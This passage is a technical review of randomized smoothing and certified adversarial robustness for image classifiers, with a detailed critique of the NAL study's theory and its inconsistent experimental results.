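| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 3.81 |
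| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 4.35 |

With the standard settings, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Taking ten times as many samples raises this limit by only about half a σ, so certifying large radii requires more noise. The limit also explains why plots of certified accuracy drop abruptly to zero at that radius.

On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, and accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 65%. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate by moving an image, still within its certified radius, to a point where two labels are almost tied.

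### Training the base network

The theorem holds for any base network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images well, which an ordinary network rarely does. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks smoothed with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 41.4% for a network trained on noisy images and 0.8% for one trained on clean images.

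The simplest remedy, which Cohen and colleagues used, is to add Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images. Stability training with noise (STN), which Li, Chen, Wang and Carin proposed in 2019, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a second term that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean image and on a noisy copy. This term encourages the outputs to agree whether or not they match the true label, while the ordinary loss pushes them towards the true label.

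SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, is adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier. Let F(x) be the network's vector of class probabilities. The attack looks for a point x′, within a fixed ℓ2 distance of x, that maximises

−log E[F(x′ + ε)_y],

the loss of the averaged prediction for the true label y. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximising the average of the losses, E[−log F(x′ + ε)_y], and found that attack ineffective.

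An attack on the average loss over noisy copies can choose a different perturbation from an attack on the averaged prediction. Suppose we test two candidate perturbations on two noisy copies each. Under the first, the true label has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, so the average probability is 0.5 and the average loss is 1.97. Under the second, both probabilities are 0.4, so the average probability is 0.4 and the average loss is 0.92. The attack on the average loss chooses the first perturbation because one copy has a very high loss. The attack on the averaged prediction chooses the second, which does more damage to the smoothed classifier.

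For each training image, SmoothAdv draws one to eight noise vectors and uses them to estimate the gradient at every PGD step. It then adds the same vectors to the perturbed image and updates the weights on the resulting copies. With m noise vectors and T attack steps, an update needs roughly m(T + 1) gradient computations per image, compared with one for plain noise training. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it does not prepare the network for noise.

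Although SmoothAdv's inner search is as heuristic as WRM's at low penalties, the certificate does not depend on it. Missing a maximum may produce a worse network, but the radius remains valid because CERTIFY measures the trained network by sampling.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020) trains without an attack and maximises the certified radius directly. An image counts as a certified error if the smoothed classifier mislabels it, or labels it correctly but with too small a radius. MACER has one loss term for each case. The first is the cross-entropy of the smoothed prediction. The second applies only to correctly classified images and equals λ · max(0, t − R), where R is the radius, t a target and λ a weight. An image that has reached the target adds nothing to this term, so training concentrates on images that fall short.

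Counting labels gives no usable gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every count unchanged. MACER therefore replaces the vote shares in Cohen's formula with the network's average class probabilities. On ImageNet, MACER took 39% less training time than adversarial training.

The table gives certified accuracy for these early methods. The MACER figures come from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which surveys earlier results.

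| Training | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (Cohen) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 49% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 56% |
| MACER | 71% | 59% | 46% | 38% | 57% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% | – |

Each entry is the best result over several networks and noise levels, so no single network achieves a whole row. For Cohen's method on CIFAR-10, the network with the best result at radius 0.5 had 75% clean accuracy, while the one at radius 1.0 had 66%. SmoothAdv and MACER use the same certificate as Cohen's method, so their gains come entirely from better base networks. Two later methods, CAT-RS and DRF, also use worst-case losses in smoothed training.

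### Diffusion models as denoisers

The theorem allows any base classifier, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. A 2020 paper by Salman and others introduced this method, called denoised smoothing, using a denoiser trained for the purpose. The method certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below the share certified with networks trained on noisy images.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. Such models generate images by gradually removing noise, and their training consists of recovering images from noisy versions. At step t of its schedule, the model expects an input of the form √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise. Dividing this by √α_t gives the image plus noise of variance (1 − α_t)/α_t. The method therefore works as follows:

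1. Find the step t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ². For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, α_t is 0.8.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary pretrained network.

CERTIFY repeats steps 2 to 4 for every noisy copy. The diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve the radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

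Generating an image from scratch takes hundreds of denoising steps, but a single step worked better for certification. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already uses all the information in the noisy image, and each further step adds new noise and may destroy some of that information. Using a single step also keeps the computation manageable when certification needs thousands of noisy copies.

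Carlini and colleagues' method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without any retraining, 14 points above the best earlier result. The gain comes partly from the classifier, which has 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on images without noise. They mark their results as using extra data, and their CIFAR-10 classifier had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. On CIFAR-10, the method matched SmoothAdv with extra data at radius 0.5, certifying 63.0% of images, but did worse than it at radius 1.0, certifying 32.1%.

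*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-controlled comparison because it tests the same diffusion method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, the architecture that Cohen and colleagues used. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.2%, compared with 43% for plain noise training, so a stronger classifier accounts for most of the improvement on this dataset.

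Hedayatnia and colleagues also address the denoiser's errors. If the true noise is σε and the model estimates it as σε̂, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̂). The error grows with σ and can move the image away from the classifier's training data. Carlini and colleagues had already improved their CIFAR-10 results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues also search for harmful noise by drawing a noise vector for each training image and taking a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising. They then train on the result. This resembles adversarial training, except that it searches over the noise and is meant to correct the denoiser's mistakes.

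| CIFAR-10 method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, large pretrained classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ResNet-110 | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, trained on harmful noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

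The ImageNet results are higher still, but the last two rows of the next table come from only 100 test images.

| ImageNet method | Test images | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise training | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no retraining | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on denoised images | 100 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
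| Diffusion denoiser, trained on harmful noise | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

With 100 images, the standard error of the 74% figure is 4.4 points, so it does not clearly exceed 71.1%. The larger gains at radii 1.0 and 1.5 are more convincing. The figures at radius 3.0 are also limited by the number of noise samples, because both diffusion papers used only 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. At σ = 1.0, CERTIFY can certify radius 3.0 only if the network mislabels at most three copies, although the theorem would allow an error rate of about 13 in 10,000.

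Denoising helps less on MNIST, where noise-trained networks are already strong. At radius 0.5, the training method SmoothMix reaches 98.2% certified accuracy, compared with 94.6% for the best denoising version by Hedayatnia and colleagues. The denoisers lead only at radius 1.25, with 92.0% to SmoothMix's 88.3%. Certified accuracy with plain noise training falls from 90.2% at radius 0.5 to 50.6% at radius 1.25.

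Other recent work changes the smoothing procedure itself. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use many denoising steps, each guided by information from the input. They treat each step as a differentially private operation and combine the privacy bounds into one robustness certificate. They report higher certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level σ vary between images, since an easy image could benefit from more noise than a difficult one. But if σ depends on the image, the attacker's perturbation δ might change it, and Cohen's theorem applies only if σ is the same at x and at x + δ. A method with variable noise must therefore also prove that the perturbation does not change σ.

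### What the guarantee costs

With α = 0.1%, CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false radius for any given image, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α, so lowering α reduces this risk with little loss of certified accuracy. The guarantee also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, whose output nobody can compute exactly. A deployed system approximates that classifier by taking a vote over a finite number of noisy samples, and it may abstain.

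Noise also reduces clean accuracy. For Cohen's ImageNet networks, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Better components reduce this drop but do not eliminate it. The classifier Carlini and colleagues used has 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet without noise. Smoothing lowered this to 82.8% in the configuration for radius 0.5 and 60.0% in the one for radius 3.0.

The most obvious drawback of randomized smoothing is the computation it requires. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 noisy images per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying one image takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes about 14 days on one card for each noise level. With off-the-shelf components, training takes little or no computation, so nearly all of it goes to certification. With WRM, training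 takes a lot of computation, but the resulting network classifies an image in a single pass.

### Faster certification

The safest way to save time is to stop sampling early. Voráček (2024) uses confidence bounds that remain valid however often the user checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the radius is settled. When Lin and colleagues tested this, the time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell only from 41.4% to 40.9%. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller saving with a stopping rule inspired by Voráček's work, which still used 7,281 of 10,000 copies on average. The saving evidently depends on the stopping rule and on how precise a radius the user wants. With early stopping, the guarantee still applies to each image separately.

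Methods that replace sampling save more computation but give weaker guarantees. Park and colleagues train a second network, or surrogate, to predict from a clean image how the votes over 10,000 noisy copies would divide. On a separate set of images, they measure how much the surrogate overstates the top class's probability. They subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction and put the result into Cohen's formula. One pass through the surrogate then gives both the label and the radius.

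On CIFAR-10, the surrogate gave a correct label with a positive radius for 70.3% of images, compared with 70.9% for full sampling. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 27.4% and 28.0%. Because the method must first collect votes for the training images, it saves computation only after certifying about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

These comparisons allow both the surrogate and sampling to fail 25% of the time, instead of the usual 0.1%. The surrogate's failure rate is also an average over images, so it repeats the same mistake whenever it is given the same image, while sampling that image again gives an independent chance of a correct certificate. The calibration also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, so the guarantee does not cover an image that an attacker has already altered.

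Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, do cover altered images. Their method, ProxC, runs the computationally intensive certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images before deployment. It then sets a confidence threshold that images without a certificate rarely pass. For a new image, the system approves the prediction if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds the threshold. ProxC guarantees that, averaged over images, at most 5% are both approved and wrongly labelled because of an attack.

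At radius 0.14 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, standard smoothing certified 56.1% of images with the correct label, using 2,000 passes through the network. ProxC approved 48.5% with the correct label, using 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. Sending rejected images to the full certificate recovered the lost coverage but raised the average to 829 passes.

ProxC is much weaker at larger radii. At 0.5 it approved 28.0% of images with the correct label, compared with 47.6% for standard smoothing, and at 0.75 it approved none. This is because the method allows for an attacker by applying Cohen's bound to the approval rate, which tightens the calibration level from 5% to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). That level is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calibration formula always counts one extra failure, which amounts to 0.2% with 500 calibration images, so no threshold can satisfy it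 at radius 0.75. A variant that takes 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image does reach that radius, but it approves only 38.9% of images, while full sampling certifies 59.8%.

Lin and colleagues report unusually high speed and accuracy, but their accuracy figures are not certified accuracies of the smoothed classifier in Cohen's theorem. Their method approximates the network's features by a linear function around the image, derives an approximate distribution for the class scores under noise, and samples from this distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. It takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and they report 81.1% accuracy at radius 0.5 for a network trained only on clean images.

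Direct sampling certified 0.8% for the same type of network trained the same way. With 100,000 copies, the sampled vote shares are accurate to within about half a percentage point, so the approximation must greatly overstate p_A on most images. A linear approximation is accurate near the image, but noise at σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28. The method's confidence interval accounts for the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not for the error of the approximation. Lin and colleagues prove an error bound, but it covers only a later step of the calculation and assumes that the scores vary little under noise.

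Of these ways to reduce the computation smoothing requires, only early stopping keeps a high-confidence guarantee for every image. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound can certify an image in one forward pass, without any noise.

### The baselines in the original comparison

Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three earlier approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness. Wong and colleagues (2018) derive a bound on a network's worst-case output from a dual optimisation problem and train the network together with that bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) carry bounds through the network layer by layer.

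The method of Wong and colleagues was the strongest of the three, but smoothing a 110-layer network gave higher certified accuracy at every radius. When both methods used the same small network, smoothing was still ahead at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the other method's heavy regularisation, which sets many of the network's weights to zero. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, because its certificates hold only with high probability, while the other method's are certain.

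WRM, whose published certificate bounds an average loss, is not among the three baselines, so the result that smoothing outperformed earlier certified defences is not direct evidence about WRM.

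## A direct test: noisy adversarial learning against WRM and smoothing

Cohen and colleagues left WRM out of their comparison, but *A Distributional Robustness Certificate by Randomized Smoothing* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020; revised 2021) tested it alongside several smoothing methods. A journal version, *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang and colleagues), appeared in 2024. The study also introduces noisy adversarial learning (NAL), which runs WRM's penalised search on images with Gaussian noise added. NAL beat WRM in these tests and, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, was far more accurate under attack than any of the smoothing methods. It had no similar lead in certified accuracy, and several of the attack results conflict with each other or with independent tests.

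### WRM's penalised search with noise

Write z for a noise vector with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. NAL replaces WRM's robust surrogate with

φ(θ; x₀, y) = max over x of E_z[ℓ(θ; x + z, y) − γ‖x + z − x₀‖₂²].

The adversary must choose x before the noise arrives, so it needs a perturbation that raises the loss on average over many noisy copies. Training works as follows:

1. Start from a training image, x = x₀.
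2. Draw r noise vectors, add each to x, and average the gradients of the penalised loss over the r noisy copies.
3. Move x along the average gradient with a step size of 0.5/γ, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until x has moved K times.
4. Add noise to the final x and update the weights on the average loss of the noisy copies.

The default is K = 4 and r = 4. At test time, the classifier adds noise to the image again. NAL is therefore close to SmoothAdv, but it penalizes distance instead of fixing a radius. It also raises the average of the losses, whereas SmoothAdv raises the loss of the averaged prediction. Cohen and colleagues had found that raising the average of the losses was ineffective for attacking a smoothed classifier.

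In the 2020 version, Yang and colleagues defined the surrogate with the maximum inside the average. This lets the adversary see the noise first and subtract it, because x and z enter the formula only through their sum. The surrogate therefore equals WRM's for every σ. The 2021 revision puts the maximum outside the average, which matches the training algorithm.

### What noise adds to the theory

As with WRM, the worst-case loss is at most γρ plus the average surrogate, but here the loss and the budget ρ refer to noisy images. The surrogate can still be computed reliably only if the function being searched has a single peak. In WRM this requires a smooth network, whereas here the noise provides the smoothness for any network.

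The key lemma is that averaging a loss between 0 and M over the noise gives a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz with constant 2M/σ². The penalised objective is therefore concave for γ ≥ 2M/σ². The lemma assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to ReLU networks. The 2020 version gave the constant as 2M, and the revision corrected it to 2M/σ².

The proof starts from the matrix of second derivatives of the smoothed loss,

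(1/σ²) · E_z[ℓ(x + z)(zzᵀ/σ² − I)],

and bounds the contributions of zzᵀ/σ² and I by M/σ² each. For the zzᵀ part, Yang and colleagues take the norm inside the average. But the average of ‖z‖² is dσ² for an image with d pixel values, and the proof uses σ². Done correctly, this step would give a bound d times as large, and d is 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

The lemma is still true, and a different argument gives a better constant. Along any direction, the curvature of the smoothed loss is (1/σ²) · E[ℓ(x + z)(t² − 1)], where t is a standard normal variable. Since ℓ lies between 0 and M, the absolute value of the curvature is at most (M/σ²) · E[max(0, t² − 1)], or 0.484M/σ², which is about a quarter of the published constant.

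Yang and colleagues also prove that, for the same weights and the same ρ, NAL's certificate is at least as tight as WRM's. Their proof assumes that the unsmoothed penalised loss is concave, the condition NAL is meant to avoid. The assumption is unnecessary, because an average over noisy points can never exceed the maximum over all points. The comparison itself is less favourable to NAL than it looks, since the noise uses up part of the budget:

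E_z‖x + z − x₀‖₂² = ‖x − x₀‖₂² + dσ².

In the one-dimensional example used for WRM, with a data point at 1, a loss of x²/2 and γ = 1, WRM's certificate was ρ + 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 raises the average loss by 0.125 and the average transport cost by 0.25, so NAL's surrogate is 0.875 and its certificate is ρ + 0.875. But to let NAL's adversary move the point as far as WRM's can, we must add 0.25 to NAL's budget, which raises its certificate to ρ + 1.125, higher than WRM's.

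### The design of the experiment

Yang and colleagues compared NAL with WRM, SmoothAdv, STN, plain training on Gaussian noise, PGD training and TRADES. They used a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. Because WRM's theory requires smooth activations, they replaced ReLU with ELU when comparing NAL with WRM, but kept ReLU for the other comparisons.

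NAL and WRM take a penalty, while SmoothAdv, TRADES and PGD training take a radius. To convert each penalty to a matching radius ε, Yang and colleagues followed the WRM paper and set ε² to the average squared distance that a 15-step penalised search moved the images. The noise level σ was 0.05 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets. The table gives the radius for each penalty.

| Penalty γ | MNIST | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet |
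|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.23 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | 0.40 | 0.28 | – |

The attacks were PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) and with 100 steps (PGD-100).

### Accuracy under attack

The next table gives accuracy at γ = 1.5, with an attack radius of 0.92 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Training | MNIST, PGD-100 | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | Tiny ImageNet, PGD-100 |
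|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAL | 98.3% (99.2%) | 66.9% | 66.7% (85.4%) | 45.7% (59.6%) |
| TRADES | 98.1% (99.2%) | 50.4% | 50.2% (79.5%) | 34.9% (56.7%) |
| SmoothAdv | 98.3% (99.2%) | 48.7% | 48.3% (80.1%) | 33.0% (56.6%) |
| STN | 97.8% (99.1%) | 32.5% | 31.9% (86.5%) | 22.7% (55.5%) |
| Gaussian noise | 97.1% (99.0%) | 23.0% | 22.5% (88.5%) | 20.7% (60.0%) |
| PGD training | 97.2% (99.0%) | 0.88% | 0.84% (91.9%) | 4.7% (63.7%) |

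On MNIST, the methods are within about a point of each other. On CIFAR-10, NAL leads the next best method by more than 16 points, with higher clean accuracy than TRADES or SmoothAdv. On Tiny ImageNet, it leads by almost 11 points.

The results for WRM appear only as curves. With ELU networks, NAL's curve is above WRM's for every γ on MNIST, both CIFAR-10 networks and Tiny ImageNet. Without numbers, the size of this advantage is hard to compare with the gaps in the table.

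The switch to ELU also lowered NAL's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with γ = 1.5, NAL's accuracy at radius 0.5 was 73.5% with ELU units and 76.8% with ReLU units. At radius 1.0, it was 54.7% with ELU and 64.7% with ReLU. A user choosing between the methods could run NAL with ReLU, although WRM can also run on a ReLU network as a heuristic, as Farnia and colleagues did.

NAL outperforms SmoothAdv at every radius when σ = 0.1. When σ = 0.05, however, SmoothAdv is slightly ahead at radius 0.75 (56.4% to 55.5%) and well ahead at 1.75 (26.0% to 13.3%). Yang and colleagues put less weight on this reversal because accuracy is mostly below 50% where it occurs.

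### Certified accuracy

Yang and colleagues also certified the smoothed networks. NAL's certified accuracy was close to SmoothAdv's on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet it was about the same as STN's or slightly lower, which they attribute to an unsuitable choice of γ. They are inconsistent about the effect of γ, recommending a relatively large value in the text but saying in a figure caption that the smaller value gave better certified accuracy.

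On the two harder datasets, NAL's penalised search brought no visible gain in certified accuracy over STN, which trains without any adversary. But NAL led STN by almost 35 points under PGD-100 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the safer basis for comparison because it comes from counting votes on noisy copies of clean images, so a weak attack cannot inflate it.

The two kinds of result also cover different radii. With σ = 0.1 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.38. To certify radius 0.92, the network would have to give the same label to all but about 2 in 10²⁰ noisy copies, and confirming that by sampling would take roughly 4 × 10²⁰ copies. At radius 0.25, which is certifiable, NAL leads STN under PGD by 5.5 points (81.6% to 76.1%). Most of NAL's advantage under attack is therefore at radii where smoothing with this much noise gives no guarantee.

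WRM has no certified-accuracy curve in this study. Any network can serve as the base of a smoothed classifier, so a WRM-trained network could have been smoothed and certified the same way. It would probably have certified few images at useful noise levels, because WRM does not train on noisy images, but the study did not test this.

### The penalty and the matching rule

The experiments use penalties far below what the lemma requires. For σ = 0.1, the condition is γ ≥ 200M, while the runs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet use γ between 0.25 and 5. On MNIST, with σ = 0.05, the condition is γ ≥ 800M and the largest γ is 3.

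A small M would not close the gap. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the lemma applies only to a capped version, and a cap below log 2 (0.69) could not separate mistakes from correct answers. With the sharper constant and the full squared distance, whose curvature is 2, the threshold at σ = 0.1 falls to about 24M, which is still at least 16.8. The penalised objective may still be concave around many images, as it was for WRM on MNIST, but the lemma does not guarantee this for any of these runs, so NAL's inner search is a heuristic, like PGD.

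The formula that matches γ to ε also has a problem. Yang and colleagues define ε² as the average of ‖x + z − x₀‖₂², which includes the noise z. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 adds 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7 to this average, but the stated ε of 0.92 gives an ε² of only 0.85. On Tiny ImageNet, the noise adds 122.9, but ε² is 0.86. The published radii therefore cannot come from the formula as written. Presumably the authors measured the distance from x to x₀ without the noise, which would be a sensible way to match the methods.

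The same term affects the certificate. For a finite set of CIFAR-10 images, every noisy distribution lies at an average squared distance of about 30 or more from the originals. No noisy distribution falls within a budget of 0.85, so a bound on the worst one within that budget is vacuous. Applying the budget to the images before adding noise fixes this, and amounts to using WRM with the smoothed loss.

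The noise in the cost also has an odd effect on training. Its average contribution to the objective is a constant, so it should not change the best x. But the algorithm estimates that average from only r noise vectors. With a step size of 0.5/γ, each update simplifies to

new x = x₀ + (average loss gradient)/(2γ) − (average of the r noise vectors).

On CIFAR-10 with r = 4 and σ = 0.1, the last term has a typical length of 2.8, three times the stated ε. If the code follows the published algorithm, NAL trains on images displaced much further than those used for SmoothAdv and TRADES, although mostly in random directions. This may explain why accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the noise from the cost. They concluded that noise is an inherent part of the design, but the update formula suggests that a sampling error was acting as extra noise augmentation.

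### Results that do not fit together

The study repeats the comparison at other penalties, and some of those results cannot be right.

| CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy under PGD-20, ε = 0.40 | Accuracy under PGD-20, ε = 1.53 |
|---|---|---|
| NAL | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 69.2% | 31.7% |
| TRADES | 67.4% | 36.7% |
| PGD training | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| STN | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 22.5% | 22.5% |

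STN and Gaussian noise training do not depend on ε, so reusing the same networks in both columns makes sense, but their accuracy under attack should still fall as the radius grows. Both figures are identical to the PGD-100 results at radius 0.92, which suggests that someone copied them. In a separate test of STN with the same σ, accuracy was 76.1% at radius 0.25, 61.6% at 0.5 and 9.3% at 1.5. Interpolating gives about 67% at 0.40, so NAL's lead over STN at that radius is about 6 points instead of 41.

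Two tables give different accuracies for NAL with K = 4 and r = 4, for example 64.7% and 66.9% at radius 1.0, but these do not conflict because the settings differ. The lower figure is for σ = 0.1 and γ = 1.5, and the higher one is for σ = 0.12 and γ = 1.16.

The change between versions of the paper is harder to explain. In the 2020 version, NAL with K = 4 and r = 4 on the same dataset and architecture scored 65.2% at radius 0.5, 39.2% at 1.0 and 11.2% at 1.75. In the 2021 version, the corresponding figures were 76.8%, 64.7% and 39.1%. The penalty is missing from the 2020 table and may differ. With the 2020 figures, NAL would have scored below SmoothAdv at σ = 0.1 at radii of 0.75 and above.

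The effect of the search settings is also erratic. This table gives accuracy at radius 1.75 for σ = 0.12 and γ = 1.16.

| Search steps K | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | did not converge | 61.0% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| 6 | 59.9% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 73.7% | 37.6% |

In this table, more steps improve measured robustness with r = 1 and reduce it with r = 4, and at K = 8 the choice of r changes accuracy by 36 points. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more steps improve robustness and that r has little effect. A longer search during training should not normally make a network easier to attack. One possible explanation is that some of these networks give PGD misleading gradients, so the attack misses adversarial perturbations.

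### Comparison with independent tests

MadryLab, a research group at MIT, publishes the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained with ordinary ℓ2 PGD on CIFAR-10. These networks are deterministic and larger than ResNet-18, and the group did not tune the training settings. The table compares their results under PGD-20 with those of Yang and colleagues.

| Network | Clean | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
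|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAL, σ = 0.1, K = 4, r = 4 | 85.2% | 81.6% | 76.8% | 64.7% | 39.1% | – |
| NAL, σ = 0.12, K = 8, r = 1 | 85.3% | 84.2% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 73.7% | – |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.1 | 80.7% | 72.6% | 62.8% | 44.0% | 20.1% | – |
| STN, σ = 0.1 | 86.7% | 76.1% | 61.6% | 28.5% | 4.4% | – |
| MadryLab, trained at radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 82.3% | 70.2% | 40.5% | – | 5.2% |
| MadryLab, trained at radius 1.0 | 81.6% | 75.5% | 68.6% | 52.7% | – | 18.6% |

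The PGD baseline in the NAL study looks broken. PGD training at ε = 0.92 gave 0.88% accuracy at that radius, whereas MadryLab's network trained at radius 1.0 had 52.7% accuracy at a slightly larger one. The clean accuracies also suggest a problem. MadryLab's networks drop from 92.8% clean accuracy at a training radius of 0.25 to 81.6% at 1.0, but the PGD networks of Yang and colleagues still had 91.9% at ε = 0.92 and 91.5% at ε = 1.53. Their training perturbations were probably too weak to have much effect.

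A working PGD baseline would have come second to NAL in the CIFAR-10 comparison, ahead of SmoothAdv and TRADES. At radius 1.0, NAL would then lead MadryLab's network by about 12 points, compared with its 21-point lead over SmoothAdv.

The NAL run with K = 8 and r = 1 is the most surprising result. It keeps 73.7% accuracy at radius 1.75, while MadryLab's best network keeps 18.6% at radius 2.0. The small difference in radius cannot account for the 55-point gap.

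Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, provide another reference point. Their leaderboard ranks robust models by accuracy under AutoAttack, which runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Each attack tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to change. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software includes these models:

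| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Best ResNet-18 variant, trained with generated images | 90.6% | 76.2% |
| ResNet-18 variant from a 2020 study of overfitting | 88.7% | 67.7% |
| MadryLab's ResNet-50, trained at radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

NAL's standard run, at 76.8%, would slightly exceed the best ResNet-18 variant. The K = 8, r = 1 run, at 83.3%, would rank behind only three models, all WideResNets with clean accuracy above 95%. Its accuracy also drops just 2 points between clean images and radius 0.5, while that of the leaderboard's best entry drops more than 10. A small network trained for 100 epochs on the standard dataset is unlikely to achieve this, especially as the r = 4 variant scores 74.9%.

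The comparison uses PGD results for NAL and AutoAttack results for the others, which favours NAL. The gap between the two attacks can be small for a deterministic network. At radius 0.5, for example, MadryLab's network kept 70.1% accuracy under PGD-100 and 69.2% under AutoAttack. The gap can be much larger for a network that adds noise at test time.

### Attacking a classifier that adds noise

Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from RobustBench. They acknowledge that noise can improve robustness and make certificates possible, but it also adds variance to the attacker's gradient estimates, which makes standard attacks "much less effective". The label may also change between runs, which changes what robust accuracy means. If a noisy classifier classifies an attacked image correctly in 70% of runs, whether the attack succeeded depends on the run or on how many votes the defender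 takes.

The usual countermeasure is expectation over transformation. At each PGD step, the attacker averages gradients over many noise vectors so that the random parts largely cancel. Croce and colleagues caution that even this may not be enough, citing work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke defences that had passed such tests. But in their contribution rules, Croce and colleagues distinguish randomised defences that only obstruct gradients from those with concrete provable guarantees, such as Cohen's.

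NAL has Cohen's guarantee up to a radius of about 0.38. It has no guarantee at 0.92 and 1.75, so the evidence for robustness there depends on how strong the attack was. In the 2020 version, Yang and colleagues specify an attack with 20 steps of size 2ε/20, but not the number of noise vectors per gradient. PGD-20 and PGD-100 gave nearly identical results, which suggests that extra steps would not help the attack. The gradients may still have been inaccurate, because an attack with noisy gradients can also stop improving after a few steps.

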